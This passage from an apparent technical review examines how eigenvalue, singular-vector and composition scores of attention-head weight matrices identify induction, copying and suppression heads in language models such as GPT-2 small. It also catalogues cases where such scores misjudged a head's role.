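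### A spectral test for induction heads

The best-known use of QK eigenvalues is a test for induction heads. At the second "Marie" in "Marie Curie … Marie", such a head has to attend to "Curie". This requires information about which token came before "Curie", because comparing "Marie" with "Curie" isn't enough. An earlier head that attends to the previous token supplies that information.

Let W_OV^prev be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. At position j this head writes W_OV^prev W_E t_{j−1}, and the later head reads the result when it forms its key. One term in the later head's attention score is then

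t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E) t_{j−1}

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token before each possible target. If its diagonal entries are large and positive, the head attends from "Marie" to whatever followed the earlier "Marie". Elhage and colleagues measured this with the same eigenvalue ratio they used for copying.

An induction head must also copy the token it finds. Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted each head in a two-layer, attention-only model by the eigenvalues of this composed QK term and those of the full OV circuit. All the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are positive.

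The test does not seem circular, even though Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition and the test examines the K-composition term again. They argue that strong composition implies nothing about the sign of the eigenvalues. They had measured composition by a Frobenius norm, which is the same for a matrix and its negative, and nothing in that choice favoured positive eigenvalues in either circuit. However, the result comes from the same model as the theory, so it does not establish how often the test would go wrong elsewhere.

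The test works because it uses the product of two heads' matrices. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, described induction heads in other two-layer models. The previous-token head copies token information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix maps it back to the usual one. A stream with just two coordinates shows what this does to the eigenvalues. Let the first coordinate hold the current token and the second hold the previous one:

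| Matrix | Rows | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| W_OV^prev: reads the first coordinate, writes the second | (0, 0), (1, 0) | 0, 0 |
| W_QK: compares the query's first coordinate with the key's second | (0, 1), (0, 0) | 0, 0 |
| W_QK W_OV^prev | (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1, 0 |

Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, but their product matches tokens perfectly. An analyst who computed the eigenvalues of each W_QK separately could therefore miss an induction head.

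Scherlis also tested how much of the heads' attention the simple account explains. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches, or to the first token when there was no match, recovered about 65%. Including two-token matches added another 10%. The matching term thus describes most of what these heads do, but a substantial part of their attention pattern follows some other rule.

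### The trace measure

Olsson and colleagues turned the composed term into a measure that covers all the earlier heads at once:

1. Run the model on a text and measure how much attention each earlier head gives, on average, to the previous token.
2. For each earlier head h, compute W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^h W_E, where W_QK belongs to the head under test.
3. Add these matrices together, weighting each by the measurement from step 1.
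4. Take the trace of the sum.

Because of step 1, the measure depends on more than the weights. It is undefined for heads in the first layer, which have no earlier heads to draw on. Olsson and colleagues compared it with a behavioural score for prefix matching. They showed each model a sequence of 25 random tokens four times over and recorded how much attention each head gave to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. The two measures correlated well in small attention-only models, though the evidence is again a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient.

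The trace grows with the size of the weights, unlike the ratio in the earlier test, so it is harder to compare between models or stages of training. When Olsson and colleagues tracked the trace through training, the curves bent at about 5 billion tokens, where the training run had changed its weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The bend came after the induction heads had formed and was unrelated to them.

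Some induction heads also use a mechanism that the measure does not cover. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head retrieves the position of the current token's previous occurrence, and that the later head attends one position after it. This information enters through the later head's query, so the composed key term can be small even though the head behaves as an induction head.

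In larger models, a head can score high on matching but low on copying. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that matches words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching but 0.20 on copying, while a head that copies literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. These are behavioural scores, but they suggest why it is useful to measure QK and OV separately.

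### A model with eight tokens

A much smaller model shows how little QK eigenvalues can reveal without the composed term. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* describes a one-layer model with two heads of size 4 and no MLPs. Its vocabulary is six names, a start marker and a marker for where it must answer. The model reads two names, then one of them again, and always correctly predicts the name that occurred only once.

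| Head | Main eigenvalues of the full QK circuit | Score | Where the answer position attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i | −0.06 | the first two names, whichever they are |
| Second | −17.5, with smaller complex values | −0.65 | the repeated name's last occurrence and the unrepeated name |

The first score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. The imaginary parts cancel, so the eigenvalues add up to −5.2 + 4.6 = −0.6. Their absolute values are 5.2, 2.8 and 2.8, which add up to 10.8, so the score is −0.6/10.8 ≈ −0.06. The paper interprets this as a near balance between suppression and amplification, and the second head's spectrum as strong inhibition.

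A reader couldn't guess what the heads do from either description. The first head works by position, and its attention pattern looked the same when the experimenter replaced every name's embedding with the average of all six. But the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E includes only token embeddings, not positions. The spectrum also depends on all eight rows of the table, although only the answer marker's row affects the answer, because no later layer uses the results from the other positions.

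As with the OV circuit, adding a constant to every entry in a row leaves the softmax output unchanged but can change the eigenvalues. An 8×8 table with −2.19 in every entry would spread attention evenly and still have an eigenvalue of −17.5. Subtracting each row's mean would remove this ambiguity, but the paper's formula doesn't do this. Part of the second head's apparent inhibition might therefore have no effect on attention. As noted earlier, random heads of this size would also often have scores some distance from zero.

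The second head's behaviour can't come from a single entry of the table either. In a one-layer model, the answer position's score for a name depends only on that name and its position, not on whether the name occurs elsewhere. Any sensitivity to repetition must arise when the softmax normalizes the names' scores together, and no spectrum of W_QK includes that step.

### Why token lists fail for QK matrices

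Singular vectors avoid some of these difficulties because they can pair different directions on the query and key sides. In the decomposition of W_QK, each term σ_k u_k v_kᵀ adds to the attention score the product of σ_k, the amount of u_k at the query position, and the amount of v_k at the key position. A head that attends from verbs to their subjects could have a verb direction for u_k and a noun direction for v_k.

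Millidge and Black had obtained coherent word lists from OV matrices by vocabulary projection, but the method failed on these vectors. They suggested that attention often performs syntactic operations, while a word list can only show a theme. Their example was the induction head, which detects a repeated token whatever the token is, so it would not be expected to favor words about law or animals.

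Two further reasons seem likely. A head that matches all tokens equally well would have many nearly equal singular values, so its individual singular vectors would be close to arbitrary. The vectors may also lie in directions that never reach the output. For example, an induction head's keys read from the subspace where the previous-token head wrote its information, and the unembedding is poorly suited to interpreting that subspace. If QK directions carry information between heads, it makes more sense to ask which earlier heads write along them.

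### Channels between heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed the composition score for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small already known to interact on indirect object identification, such as the inhibition heads and the name mover L9H9. The score was often no higher for these pairs than for a random head, although it should have been high.

Splitting the earlier head into its singular components gave a much clearer result. The composition score for one component of an OV matrix, σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, with a later head's queries is

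‖W_QKᵀ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ‖_F / (‖W_QK‖_F σ_k) = ‖W_QKᵀ u_k‖ / ‖W_QK‖_F

The singular value and the read direction both cancel, so a component's score measures only how strongly the later head's queries respond to the direction u_k that the earlier head writes. The square of the full matrix's score is an average of the squared component scores, weighted by σ_k², so many weak components can hide a strong one. Suppose 63 components score 0.04, about what a random direction in GPT-2 small would score, and one scores 0.4. If their singular values are equal, the full matrix scores only 0.06.

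One component of the inhibition head L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the head's average component for composition with L9H9. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. L3H0, which detects repeated tokens, passes information to the inhibition heads through two components. Merullo and colleagues did not find such a channel between previous-token heads and induction heads. That may be because induction depends on exactly which token came before, and one or two dimensions can't distinguish 50,000 tokens. GPT-2's use of positions for induction could also contribute.

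They then tested whether the model uses these channels. They defined an inhibition score as L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Zeroing the dominant component's singular value in one head at a time generally reduced this score by 7–14%, though doing so in L7H3 had little effect. Moderate reductions like these are expected when several heads carry the same signal.

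A stronger intervention replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of one write direction. For one component of L8H10, the sign of the multiple determined whether L9H9 attended less to the first or the second name in the sentence. This held for both orders of the names, on 200 prompts. Since the replacement contained nothing from the prompt, the channel must carry a name's position and not the name itself. Random heads and other components had no comparable effect.

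The same kind of signal helps explain why GPT-2 small is weak at recalling items from lists. The model seems to index the items in a three-dimensional subspace, which becomes crowded as the list grows. When Merullo and colleagues intervened on this mechanism, accuracy on their recall task often improved by over 20%.

The method also recovered almost the whole known circuit from the weights. This is impressive, but Merullo and colleagues already knew which heads interact and could look for the component that connects them. In an unfamiliar model, an analyst would face thousands of components without knowing which high scores matter.

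### Splitting up a single attention score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use the singular vectors together with the vectors from an actual prompt. For a given pair of positions, they write the attention score as

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k (x_iᵀ u_k) σ_k (v_kᵀ x_j)

They include the biases by appending a 1 to each vector, which makes the matrix 769 × 769 but still leaves at most 64 terms. They then discard as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. For example, if the terms are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −1, they discard the last five, which sum to −1. The remaining two sum to 9, close to the full score of 8.

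Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. The rule produces some of this sparsity, because it always keeps large positive terms and drops those that cancel. By a rough calculation, it would keep only about four of 64 random terms if their total were one standard deviation above zero, and about ten if it were two. A count of 20 is therefore unremarkable. Two or three terms are better evidence of a sparse code, especially because Franco and Crovella studied pairs that receive more than half of a head's attention, whose total scores should be high.

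To trace a circuit, they measure how much each earlier head wrote along the remaining directions. At the looking position, an earlier head with output o contributes

Σ_k √σ_k u_kᵀ o

and at the target position v_k takes the place of u_k. On 256 prompts for indirect object identification, the connections included many that earlier studies had found with path patching. This approach needs only one run of the model per prompt and no comparison sentences. It also showed that the relevant singular vectors change with the input, which a score computed from the weights alone can't capture.

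The singular vectors remained hard to interpret as token lists. But Franco and Crovella could interpret how a prompt's tokens were arranged along the vectors, which may be why they succeeded where Millidge and Black did not.

### Circuits for individual prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced the noise rule with a test of what changes the attention. Their method, ACC++, proceeds as follows:

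1. Choose a head and a pair of positions between which it attends.
2. Split the residual stream at the looking position into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each singular vector u_k, so that every combination of component and direction becomes a candidate signal.
4. Estimate each candidate's effect on the attention weight, then remove the strongest ones in turn until the weight falls below a threshold.

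They repeat the procedure for the target position with the vectors v_k. Step 4 uses the weight after the softmax, so a signal counts only if it raises one position above its competitors, not if it raises all positions equally.

The resulting circuits for indirect object identification are much smaller than those from a 2025 version of the method:

| Model | Nodes, 2025 and 2026 | Connections, 2025 and 2026 | Signals with an interpretable description |
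|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205, 85 | 639, 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123, 76 | 354, 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688, 87 | 7,086, 215 | 31% |

Most signals used a single singular direction. To interpret a signal, Franco and colleagues collected the passages that activated it most, then used language models to write a short description and judge whether it fitted these passages better than random ones. The last column gives the share of signals that passed a statistical test. The figures show that many signals respond to something consistent, but the descriptions may be incomplete, since a vague one could pass. The share was lowest in Gemma, the largest of the three models.

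In GPT-2 small, L9H9 relies on different signals to find the correct name depending on whether that name comes first or second. When the repeated name comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. L8H6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", which leads L9H9 to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, L9H9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The combined signals it receives at "to" point in partly opposite directions in the two cases. This agrees well with Merullo and colleagues' experiment, in which reversing the sign of one direction made L9H9 avoid the other name.

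L9H9 has the same QK matrix in both cases. Its singular vectors identify the channels it can respond to, but the prompt determines which of those channels carry a signal. The pattern also differs between models, since circuits in Pythia-160M grouped by the wording of the sentence rather than by the order of the names. ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, and its results depend on the chosen threshold.

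### Large singular values that the data do not use

Studies of vision transformers have also treated QK singular vectors as pairs of interacting directions. Franco and colleagues cite a 2024 example by Pan and colleagues. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates how much an image patch's position and its content contribute to each pair. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, a few pairs with large singular values accounted for most of the interaction.

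A large singular value does not guarantee that a direction matters, however. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, point out that if every target has the same amount of v_k, the term adds the same number to every score and softmax removes it. They therefore rank each pair by

importance = σ_k √(variance of u_kᵀx × variance of v_kᵀx)

with the variances taken across tokens in a small sample of data. In four layers of RoBERTa-base, a model that answers questions by marking a passage, they kept an average of 29 of the 64 pairs in each head. Its F1 score fell by only 0.16 points, from 83.01 to 82.85.

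The ranking made a large difference in other layers. On a second set of questions, the full model scored 70.81. Cutting the middle layers by importance lowered the score to 59.77, while cutting them by singular value alone lowered it to 20.73, even though that cut kept about ten more pairs per head. An analyst who looks only at the largest singular values could therefore study directions that barely affect attention and overlook ones that the model's performance depends on.

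However, not every QK matrix is mostly redundant. In MiniLM, a smaller question-answering model, the score was 55.58 after pairs were removed from the layers that the method had marked as redundant, but 5.94 after the same removal from three other layers.

The formula can also discard pairs that matter. It gives a pair zero importance if either variance is zero, but a term can still affect attention unless the targets don't vary in v_k. If all positions have the same amount of u_k and the targets differ in v_k, the head favors the same targets from every position. A head that always attends to punctuation could work this way, and the formula would discard the direction responsible.

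### Rotary encoding gives a head many QK matrices

In the many newer models that rotate queries and keys to encode position, a method called rotary position encoding, the score is

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K x_j

where Δ is the distance between the positions and R(Δ) is a rotation. R pairs up the head's coordinates and turns each pair at its own speed. In the standard design, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of a radian.

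The usual W_QK is the special case Δ = 0, which describes only a position attending to itself. Suppose a head has just one pair of coordinates, and W_QK is the identity matrix on that pair. At distance 0, both eigenvalues are 1 and the head matches like with like. If the pair turns by one radian per token, the eigenvalues at distance 3 are cos 3 ± i sin 3, or about −0.99 ± 0.14i, and a unit-length query scores almost −1 against an identical key. The eigenvalues therefore suggest matching at distance 0 and the opposite at distance 3. With the slowest-turning pair, the head would still match like with like at a distance of 1,000 tokens.

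Sanyal and colleagues note that at every distance, the rotation acts inside the head, so it can't make the head read a direction that W_Q or W_K ignores. They used the singular vectors at distance zero as an approximation in Llama-2-7B. Cutting four layers that their method marked as redundant raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, while cutting four others raised it to 8.11. Franco and colleagues instead apply the rotation to the residual-stream vectors before the calculation. This gives one exact matrix per head, but the vectors then depend on position, so the matrix alone does not describe how the head behaves at different distances.

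### An invariant that measures sensitivity to distance

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, turned this dependence on distance into a measurement. The invariant ρ is the average, over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length, of

‖W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K‖_F² / ‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖_F²

The numerator measures how much the QK matrix at distance Δ differs from the one at distance zero. For the head with one pair of coordinates, the expression equals 2 − 2 cos φ, where φ is the rotation angle. It averages about 2 over many turns and stays near 0 if the pair hardly rotates. A low ρ therefore means the head scores content much the same way at any distance.

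An induction head should have a low ρ, since it has to recognise an earlier copy of a token wherever it occurs. Bento compared ρ with each head's behaviour on repeated random sequences in four models:

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
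| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

These correlations are substantial for a number computed without any text. However, Bento describes a low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction, because ρ measures what a head's geometry allows, which may differ from what the head does. A head that finds any earlier verb, at any distance, could have an equally low ρ. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the lowest 30% contains about 300 candidates for ten induction heads. The claim that a low ρ is necessary is itself based on the pattern in these four models. The definition of ρ doesn't rule out a head with a higher value performing induction over some range of distances.

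The invariant ρ also has no sign, so a head that attends to tokens similar to the current one and one that attends to dissimilar tokens have the same ρ if their QK matrices are negatives of each other. Bento also acknowledges that ρ can change even when the attention pattern after softmax does not, and the same is true of the eigenvalues of the eight-token model. An analyst could narrow the list by checking the remaining heads for positive eigenvalues in both the composed QK term and the OV circuit, but in a model with rotary encoding, the QK check would require choosing a distance between tokens.

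## Where have these scores misjudged what a head does?

In most documented cases, the score described the head's OV matrix correctly, but someone drew the wrong conclusion from it about the head's role. Cases where the score itself was wrong are harder to find, partly because researchers who study heads by experiment seldom compute eigenvalue scores for the same heads. One well-known dispute about a head's role did not start from a weight-based score, though the weights would have helped settle it.

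### Grammar read into an induction head

The clearest case involving the eigenvalue copying score is L5H0, the only head that stood out as copying in the small character-level model mentioned earlier. The quotation mark had the largest entry on the diagonal of the head's full OV circuit, so the experimenter guessed that the head handled quotations by attending to an unpaired mark and promoting its partner. Tests on a few handwritten sentences showed instead that L5H0 was an induction head, attending to whichever character had followed the previous occurrence of the current one. For example, changing a repeated "cat" to "dog" moved its attention from "a" to "o".

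L5H0 mostly attended to the latest bracket, whether or not it was already matched. In "A (B (C) D", it attended more to the second "(", which is already closed, than to the first, which is still open. The off-diagonal entries had suggested a second rule, that the head closes brackets, because attending to "(" raised the logit of ")" and attending to ")" lowered the logit of "(".

The copying score was right, since induction heads do copy. Both wrong guesses came from treating entries of the OV table as evidence about when the head acts. The tests used only a few prompts on one tiny model, but they were enough to rule out the simple versions of both rules.

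### L8H11, a name copier that often copies no name

L8H11 in GPT-2 small is the best-documented case for token-recovery scores. Elhelo and Geva gave it a name-copying score of 0.88 from its weights. They used the strict version of the test, so for about 116 of the 132 names on their list, the name itself was the head's top output. They then ran the model and checked the head's actual output:

| How the head was tested | Share of names copied |
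|---|---|
| Weights alone | 0.88 |
| "This is a document about" followed by the name | 0.23 |
| A list that repeats two other names, followed by the name and an arrow | 0.92 |

Elhelo and Geva attribute the gap to attention. The OV matrix is the same in both prompts, but the head may attend more to the name in one than in the other. The layout of the prompts fits this explanation. In the first prompt, they measured the output at the name itself, so the head could copy the name only by attending to its own position. In the second, the last position is presumably the arrow, from which the head can attend to the name before it, and the two earlier examples show a pattern of repetition.

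The score of 0.88 therefore describes well what L8H11 writes when it attends to a name. It would be a poor estimate of how often the head copies names in running text, almost four times too high for the first prompt and slightly too low for the second. Scores for other heads also misestimate how often they copy, which is why the correlations between weights and behaviour often fell once heads could attend normally.

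### Induction heads that pass on a position

A head can also copy tokens in general but contribute something else to a particular task. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, L5H5 and L6H9 are induction heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John". An ordinary induction head would then predict "went" again.

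Wang and colleagues confirmed that the two heads, L5H5 and L6H9, can do this. They ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. Both heads were among the five that attended most to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token. A copying score would have been correct if it had classified them as copying heads.

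In the IOI circuit, however, the S-inhibition heads read the induction heads' output and use it to steer the name movers away from "John". To find out what information this output carries, Wang and colleagues replaced it, together with the output of the duplicate-token heads, which attend directly to the first "John", with output from altered sentences. Changing the position signal reduced the model's preference for the right name at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Changing the names but keeping their positions reduced it less than 8% as much.

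The heads' outputs therefore carried the position of the first "John" and almost no information about which name it was. The signal seems to concern the distance between the two occurrences. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the names, the logit difference moved only from 3.56 to 3.57.

Because the experiment patched both types of head at once, it does not show how much of the signal comes from the induction heads. A separate test suggests that they matter, since knocking out L5H5, L6H9 and two less precise induction heads reduced the circuit's logit difference from about 3.1 to 0.97.

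No token-based OV score could have revealed this role, because the columns of W_U W_OV W_E correspond to tokens and the calculation leaves out the position vectors. Multiplying the position vectors by W_OV could show whether a head carries them, but not how these heads encode a distance. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the mechanism works or analyse these heads' weights, so there is no published score to call wrong here. However, it would have been natural to infer the heads' role from copying, and that inference would have been wrong.

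### Suppression credited to factual knowledge

Researchers later came to see L10H7 and L11H10, the negative name movers of GPT-2 small, as heads that also help the model remember facts. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave the model prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat the false answer, "Google", or recall the true one, "Apple". It favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

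For each head, Ortu and colleagues subtracted its direct contribution to the true answer's logit from its direct contribution to the false answer's logit. L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly favoured the false answer, as expected of heads known to copy names. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer and accounted for 33% and 37% of all contributions in that direction. Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised that share to about 50%.

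A difference between two logits can fall because a head promotes the true answer, "Apple", or because it suppresses the false one, "Google". Ortu and colleagues checked the two logits separately and found suppression. L10H7 changed the false answer's logit by −1.13 and L11H10 by −1.05, the lowest values of any head, while their contributions to the true answer's logit were below average for their layers. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed that heads favoring the true answer work by lowering the false answer's logit in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

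*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* tested whether the heads suppress what the model treats as false or whatever it is about to copy. The test put the true answer in the first sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple". Strengthening the heads with a larger multiplier steadily lowered the share of true answers, which should not happen if the heads suppressed only falsehoods. In GPT-2 small, the share was below 90% with a multiplier of five and below 70% with a multiplier of ten. In Pythia-6.9B, it also fell below 70% with a multiplier of ten, with mostly "the" or "also" replacing the true answer.

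The original prompts also made the heads look more like a source of knowledge than they are. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer appeared in the subject of the sentence, as "Microsoft" does in "Microsoft Office". With a multiplier of ten, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts. Of the other prompts, it gave the true answer to only 23% and neither the true nor the false answer to 45%. Suppressing the false answer evidently helps most when the true one appears elsewhere in the prompt.

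These multipliers push the heads far outside their normal range, so the experiment shows what the heads suppress under that scaling but doesn't measure how often they damage true statements in ordinary use. The result still agrees with the broader evidence for copy suppression. Wang and colleagues had already found that the negative name movers lower the logit of the correct next token in repeated random sequences, which contain no facts.

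This confusion arose from logits that Ortu and colleagues measured while the model ran, not from a weight-based score. McDougall and colleagues' OV and QK tables for L10H7 both favour the later account, general copy suppression, as the simpler explanation. The tables don't rule out some sensitivity to truth, which could enter through the context.

### Token lists that give a topic but not a role

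*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* used the singular vectors of OV matrices to test whether heads in Pythia-6.9B specialise by subject, not to decide between the two accounts of suppression. The researchers grouped the prompts by type of answer, such as a location, a language or an organisation, and measured each head's effect within each group. They then compared these effects with the head's token lists.

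| Head | Effect on the choice of answer | Token lists |
|---|---|---|
| L20H18 | favours the true answer, mainly for locations and languages | locations and languages |
| L21H7 | favours the true answer, mainly for organisations | food, clothing and hobbies |
| L24H5 | favours the false answer for locations and the true one for languages | English-speaking Commonwealth countries |
| L15H17 | favours the false answer in general | mostly grammatical words |

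The lists for L20H18 would have led an analyst to the right subject, but those for L21H7 would not have. The singular vectors of L21H7 may still describe its matrix well, since the prompts about organisations may use directions further down the list. L21H7 also contributed much less than L20H18.

The lists for L24H5 are coherent and identify the right subject, but they don't show that the head has opposite effects on two closely related types of answer. A singular vector has no fixed sign, and the lists don't show what the head attends to. Lists without a theme can also be informative, as with L15H17, because a head that copies whatever it attends to need not have a subject.

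The gender direction in L11H7 of GPT-2 small is a clearer failure of the same kind, because it was about equally active on prompts about men and women. In each of these cases, the list could fairly describe a direction in the matrix, but it did not reveal the head's part in the task. Measuring how much the direction's activity varies across relevant prompts would have shown this.

### Words that span several tokens

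A score that checks whether a token promotes itself could miss a head that copies whole words, such as the concept induction heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Suppose the tokeniser splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is due to appear again, a head that copies one token at a time would attend to "w", while a concept induction head would attend to "wing", where earlier layers have gathered information about the whole word.

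The study finds these heads with the following test:

1. Write a sequence of random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, then repeat the random tokens and the first token of the word.
2. Prepare a second prompt in which the first half consists of unrelated tokens, so that the model has nothing to copy.
3. Take one head's output from the first prompt, at the position just before the repeated word, and insert it into the second prompt.
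4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the word's second token.

In the example, the head's output comes from the position that predicts "w", but the test measures its effect on "ax". A head that helps with "ax" is probably carrying the word as a unit. For comparison, the study gives each head a token-copying score, based on how much its output raises the probability of a random next token.

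The two scores were not correlated, though a few heads rank high on both. A high concept score did not just reflect copying several tokens in advance. When random tokens replaced the word, the largest effects on the second token were at most a third as large.

Removing heads separated the two kinds of copying further. In Llama-2-7B, removing the top concept heads made the model worse at translating and at naming synonyms and antonyms, but left its ability to copy nonsense intact. Removing the top token-copying heads did the opposite. With 32 of them removed, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat exactly. The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

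In another experiment, the researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a prompt translating a word from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often produced the first prompt's word in Chinese. The heads thus seem to carry a meaning that later parts of the model can express in whichever language the context requires.

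Behavioural tests of token copying clearly miss many of these heads. It is not established whether weight-based scores miss them too, because the study's main experiments include neither an eigenvalue score nor a token-recovery score from the OV matrices. The usual token-recovery test is likely to miss them for two reasons. It would use the effective embedding of "wing" alone, which lacks the information that the word is "waxwing". It would also check for "wing" among the outputs, although a head that copied the word perfectly should promote "w".

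The eigenvalue score might do better. If a head returns the direction for a word's meaning with its sign unchanged, that direction can contribute a positive eigenvalue to W_OV even if no single token represents it. The full-circuit version, which weights directions by how token embeddings vary, could still give that direction little weight. A direct test would apply each concept head's OV matrix to the residual stream at the end of multi-token words and check whether the output promotes those words' first tokens.

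Elhelo and Geva expect their method to miss idioms and positional features, because it can only represent a function as pairs of tokens. It handles input words of several tokens better than functions whose outputs have no single-token form.

### Several functions in one head

A head can also have more than one function, and a single score then averages them. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which traces features in a layer's attention output back to individual heads, gives an example from GPT-2 small. Head L10H2 seemed to be involved in both copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completing web addresses. The experimenters built a set of prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both sets, removing L10H2 had a large effect on the loss compared with removing the other heads.

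Wang and colleagues had listed L10H2 as a backup name mover, so it has at least three documented uses. A name-copying score measures only one of them. The eigenvalue score covers the whole matrix but cannot separate its parts. If ten eigenvalues of 1 came from copying digits and ten of −1 from suppressing something else, the score would be zero, the same as for a head that only maps each day of the week to the next. L10H2's actual spectrum may look nothing like this, and the study reports no copying score that could be called wrong.

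Some differences between heads lie outside the OV matrix. The same study compares L5H1 and L5H5, two induction heads in one layer. Among the ten features most strongly linked to L5H1, several respond only when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage, as when "AB" recurs and "C" should follow. L5H5 mainly responds to single-token matches. Both heads copy what they find, so their copying scores could be identical and both correct. The difference in matching offers a reason why a model would have induction heads that otherwise look redundant.

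Heads with several functions seem to be common. Elhelo and Geva grouped their relations into four categories. Among heads that implemented at least one relation, the share that implemented relations from more than one category was 38% in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in two Pythia models and 11% in two Llama-3.1 models. Some of these extra functions may be only side effects of copying.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found that in both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score was also by far the strongest function-vector head. Function-vector heads pass later layers information about which task the examples in a prompt call for. In translation, inserting the outputs of concept heads as a group changed the word and kept the language, while inserting those of function-vector heads as a group changed the language and kept the word. A label based only on copying would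 miss the shared head's apparent role in conveying the task.

Like an average over a spectrum, an average over prompts can hide large values that cancel out. On the full set of prompts in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, L24H5 favoured the false answer by an average of only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The head had substantial effects in opposite directions on different prompts, but an analyst looking for influential heads would probably have skipped it because its average effect was so small.

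### One function spread over several heads

The opposite problem arises when no single head performs the whole function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits each of a layer's weight matrices, rather than individual heads, into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, like the terms of a singular value decomposition. Unlike those terms, the pieces can outnumber the matrix's rank and need not be orthogonal. Training favours pieces of which only a few are needed for any given input. The model should give nearly the same output when any combination of the others is removed, even one chosen to change the output as much as possible.

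The researchers applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In the attention layers, the pieces it found typically spanned several heads. They can do so because a layer's value matrix, for example, contains the value matrices of all its heads, and the method doesn't confine a piece to one head. The singular vectors of one head's OV matrix could at best show that head's share of such a piece.

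The study compares the OV matrices of heads that attend to the previous token, using a similarity measure weighted by the data so that directions the model uses more count for more. These heads seem to read from largely separate subspaces. If so, each head moves a different part of the information about the previous token, and an accurate score for one head may describe only a fraction of what the group does.

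Scoring heads individually can miss copying that several heads do together. Suppose three heads in one layer attend to the same token. Each raises that token's logit by 2 and the logit of one unrelated token by 3, and the unrelated token is different for each head. Every head fails a test that requires the attended token to come first. Their combined output passes, because it raises the attended token by 6 and each unrelated token by only 3. A top-five test has the same problem if each head raises its own set of at least five unrelated tokens more than the attended token.

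The eigenvalue score is less vulnerable to this error. The trace of a sum of matrices is the sum of their traces, so if the combined circuit has a positive trace, at least one head must have one too. When several heads copy jointly, copying on average must therefore show up in at least one head's eigenvalue score. This guarantee doesn't extend to a mapping from one token to another, because such a mapping need not contribute to the trace.

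The group test suggested earlier, adding the heads' OV matrices, can mislead when the heads attend to different places. Elhelo and Geva found that Llama-3.1 heads sharing a value matrix often implement the same relation or its suppressing counterpart. The OV matrices of a promoting head and a suppressing head could sum to nearly zero, even though the model uses the two heads in different contexts.

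### How often do these errors happen?

No one has published an error rate for any of the three kinds of score. Estimating one would require choosing heads without regard to their scores and establishing their roles through experiments on varied text. The closest substitute is Elhelo and Geva's comparison with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. It found name-copying heads outside that circuit, but these aren't necessarily false positives, because they may play a role in other tasks.

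The documented cases do at least suggest which quick check to run before giving a head a name:

| Possible error | Example | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring when a head acts from its OV matrix | L8H11; bracket entries in the character-level model | Look at its attention on a few differently worded prompts |
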